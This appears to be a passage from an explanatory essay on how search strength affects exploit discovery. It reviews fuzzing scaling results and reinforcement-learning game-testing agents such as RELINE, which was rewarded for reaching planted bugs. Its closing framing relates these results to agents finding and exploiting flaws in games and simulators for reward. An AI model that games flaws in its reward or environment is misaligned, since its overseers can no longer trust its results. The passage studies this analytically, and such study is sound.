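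### The cost of each further bug

In program repair, one exploit is enough to end the search, whereas fuzzing keeps collecting flaws. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find crashes. Many fuzzers randomly alter existing inputs and keep any altered input that reaches new code as a starting point for further changes. This is close to evolution, with reaching new code as the measure of fitness.

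Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, asked how the number of bugs found depends on the number of machines. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, which took more than four years of processor time. Each LibFuzzer run lasted six hours, with four runs on each of 263 programs and 20 runs on each of 25 others, all of which contained at least one known vulnerability. Each AFL run lasted at least 96 hours, with ten runs on each of six programs.

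They found that every doubling of machines added roughly the same number of new bugs, so a linear increase in new bugs requires exponentially more machines. Finding the same bugs again was much easier, because twice as many machines needed only half the time. In the runs on 263 programs, one machine needed 5 hours and 55 minutes to produce 166 crashing runs, while 512 machines would need less than a minute.

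A hypothetical program shows how both can be true. Its easiest bug appears once in a million random inputs, the next once in two million, and each later bug is half as frequent as the one before, without end. One machine tries eight million inputs a day. The middle column is the sum of the chances of finding each bug, calculated with the formula for hitting a rare exploit.

| Machines | Bugs found in one day, on average | Average time to find the one-in-64-million bug |
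|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 8 days |
| 2 | 5.3 | 4 days |
| 8 | 7.3 | 1 day |
| 1,024 | 14.3 | 11 minutes |

Doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find each bug, but it brings only about one more bug within a day's reach, because each bug in this program is twice as rare as the one before. The result depends on these differences in rarity. If the program instead had ten bugs that each appeared once in 64 million inputs, one machine would find 1.2 of them in a day on average and eight machines would find 6.3. Böhme and Falk acknowledge that their law fails when all bugs are equally likely.

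They simulated having thousands of machines by rescaling the records of real runs. For eight machines, they divided all the times by eight, so a bug found after 64 minutes counted as found after 8. The finding about known bugs follows directly from this procedure. The finding about new bugs also depends on how discoveries were spread over the real runs. In those runs, the number of bugs grew with the logarithm of the hours spent, so this finding is about running time rather than the number of machines.

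The procedure also assumes that machines share every useful input immediately. In a preliminary test with up to 32 fuzzers running in parallel, they covered new code much faster when they shared inputs. Without sharing, they were hardly any faster than fuzzers that learn nothing from earlier inputs.

LibFuzzer stops at the first crash, so the bug counts come from running it on many programs at once and don't show how quickly it would find a second or third bug in the same program. The evidence for single programs comes from code coverage, which followed the same pattern in nearly all of the 12 programs with detailed results. For three of the six programs run with AFL, even exponentially more machines couldn't produce a steady gain in useful inputs.

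If exploits in games and simulators vary in difficulty as bugs do, a longer search should keep finding new ones at a decreasing rate, and the later ones should be rarer. That would support the claims that stronger search finds more distinct exploits and that it finds exploits needing rarer sequences of actions. It wouldn't show that an agent would use them, because a fuzzer records every crash, whether or not the crash would increase an agent's reward.

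The pattern also describes only one way of strengthening a search, which is to run more of it. Cornelius Aschermann, one of the security specialists whose reactions Böhme and Falk collected, objected that how hard a bug is to find isn't fixed. For example, a fuzzer that knows the grammar of valid inputs can cover more code with a fraction of the computing power. So a bug that is extremely rare for one method may be common for another, as the treasure room curse in Montezuma's Revenge was for Go-Explore.

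### Agents that test games

Researchers also train agents to test games. Wuji, a system by Zheng and colleagues, combines evolution with reinforcement learning and, according to *A Lightweight Approach of Human-Like Playtesting* (2021), is meant to balance winning the game against exploring it. *Multi-Label Perceptual Bug Detection in Video Games using Deep Learning* (2026) explains that it looks for crashes, places where a player gets stuck, logical errors and unbalanced play. A bug count for the combined system can't show how much each part of the search contributed. Measuring that would require running each part alone on the same game for the same time. This would be hard for outsiders, because *Towards Automated Video Game Testing* (2022) says the test game was an undisclosed online game, and the developers of the rival playtesting tool asked for Wuji without success.

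Tufano, Aghajani and colleagues (2022), in *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games*, used a comparison that separates skill from the incentive to find flaws. They placed artificial performance bugs in two simple games. In CartPole, where the player moves a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on it, a bug appeared when the cart reached a certain stretch on either side. In MsPacman, a version of Pac-Man, a bug appeared at each of four gates in the maze.

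Tufano and colleagues compared three agents. One acted at random, and one learned to play the game in the ordinary way. The third, RELINE, used the same learning algorithm and number of training games as the second, but also earned 50 points for each bug it reached, compared with 1 point for each dot eaten in MsPacman or each step of balance in CartPole. They trained ten agents of each learning kind and tested each one on 1,000 games. The table shows the average number of those games in which an agent found the bugs.

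| Bugs found in a single game | Random agent | Ordinary learning agent | RELINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: at least 1 of 2 | 12 | 715 | 965 |
| CartPole: both | 0 | 5 | 102 |
| MsPacman: at least 1 of 4 | 24 | 700 | 971 |
| MsPacman: all 4 | 1 | 25 | 879 |

Agents encountered many more bugs once they learned to play, partly because a random player loses too quickly to get anywhere. But an agent rewarded only for points rarely went to all four gates. It did so in 25 of 1,000 games, and adding a reward for bugs raised that to 879 with the same algorithm. The number of flaws an agent meets therefore depends heavily on whether it is rewarded for them, so bug counts from fuzzers and test agents will overstate how many an ordinary agent would encounter.

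Agents with the same training varied widely around these averages. For both bugs in CartPole, RELINE's average was 102 games, but the median was 47 and the standard deviation 177. With only one or two agents, the bonus could have seemed to work very well or hardly at all.

Tufano and colleagues then looked for real slowdowns in SuperTuxKart, a 3D racing game. Over 1,000 games each, RELINE found 173 points on the map where the game reliably took too long to draw a frame, the random agent found 90, and the ordinary learning agent found 33. The random agent never got far from the starting line, but it wandered all over that area, including well off the track where a human would hardly go. Training had made the ordinary agent a far better driver, but its reward kept it near the middle of the track and moving towards the finish, so it probably passed through much the same places in every race.
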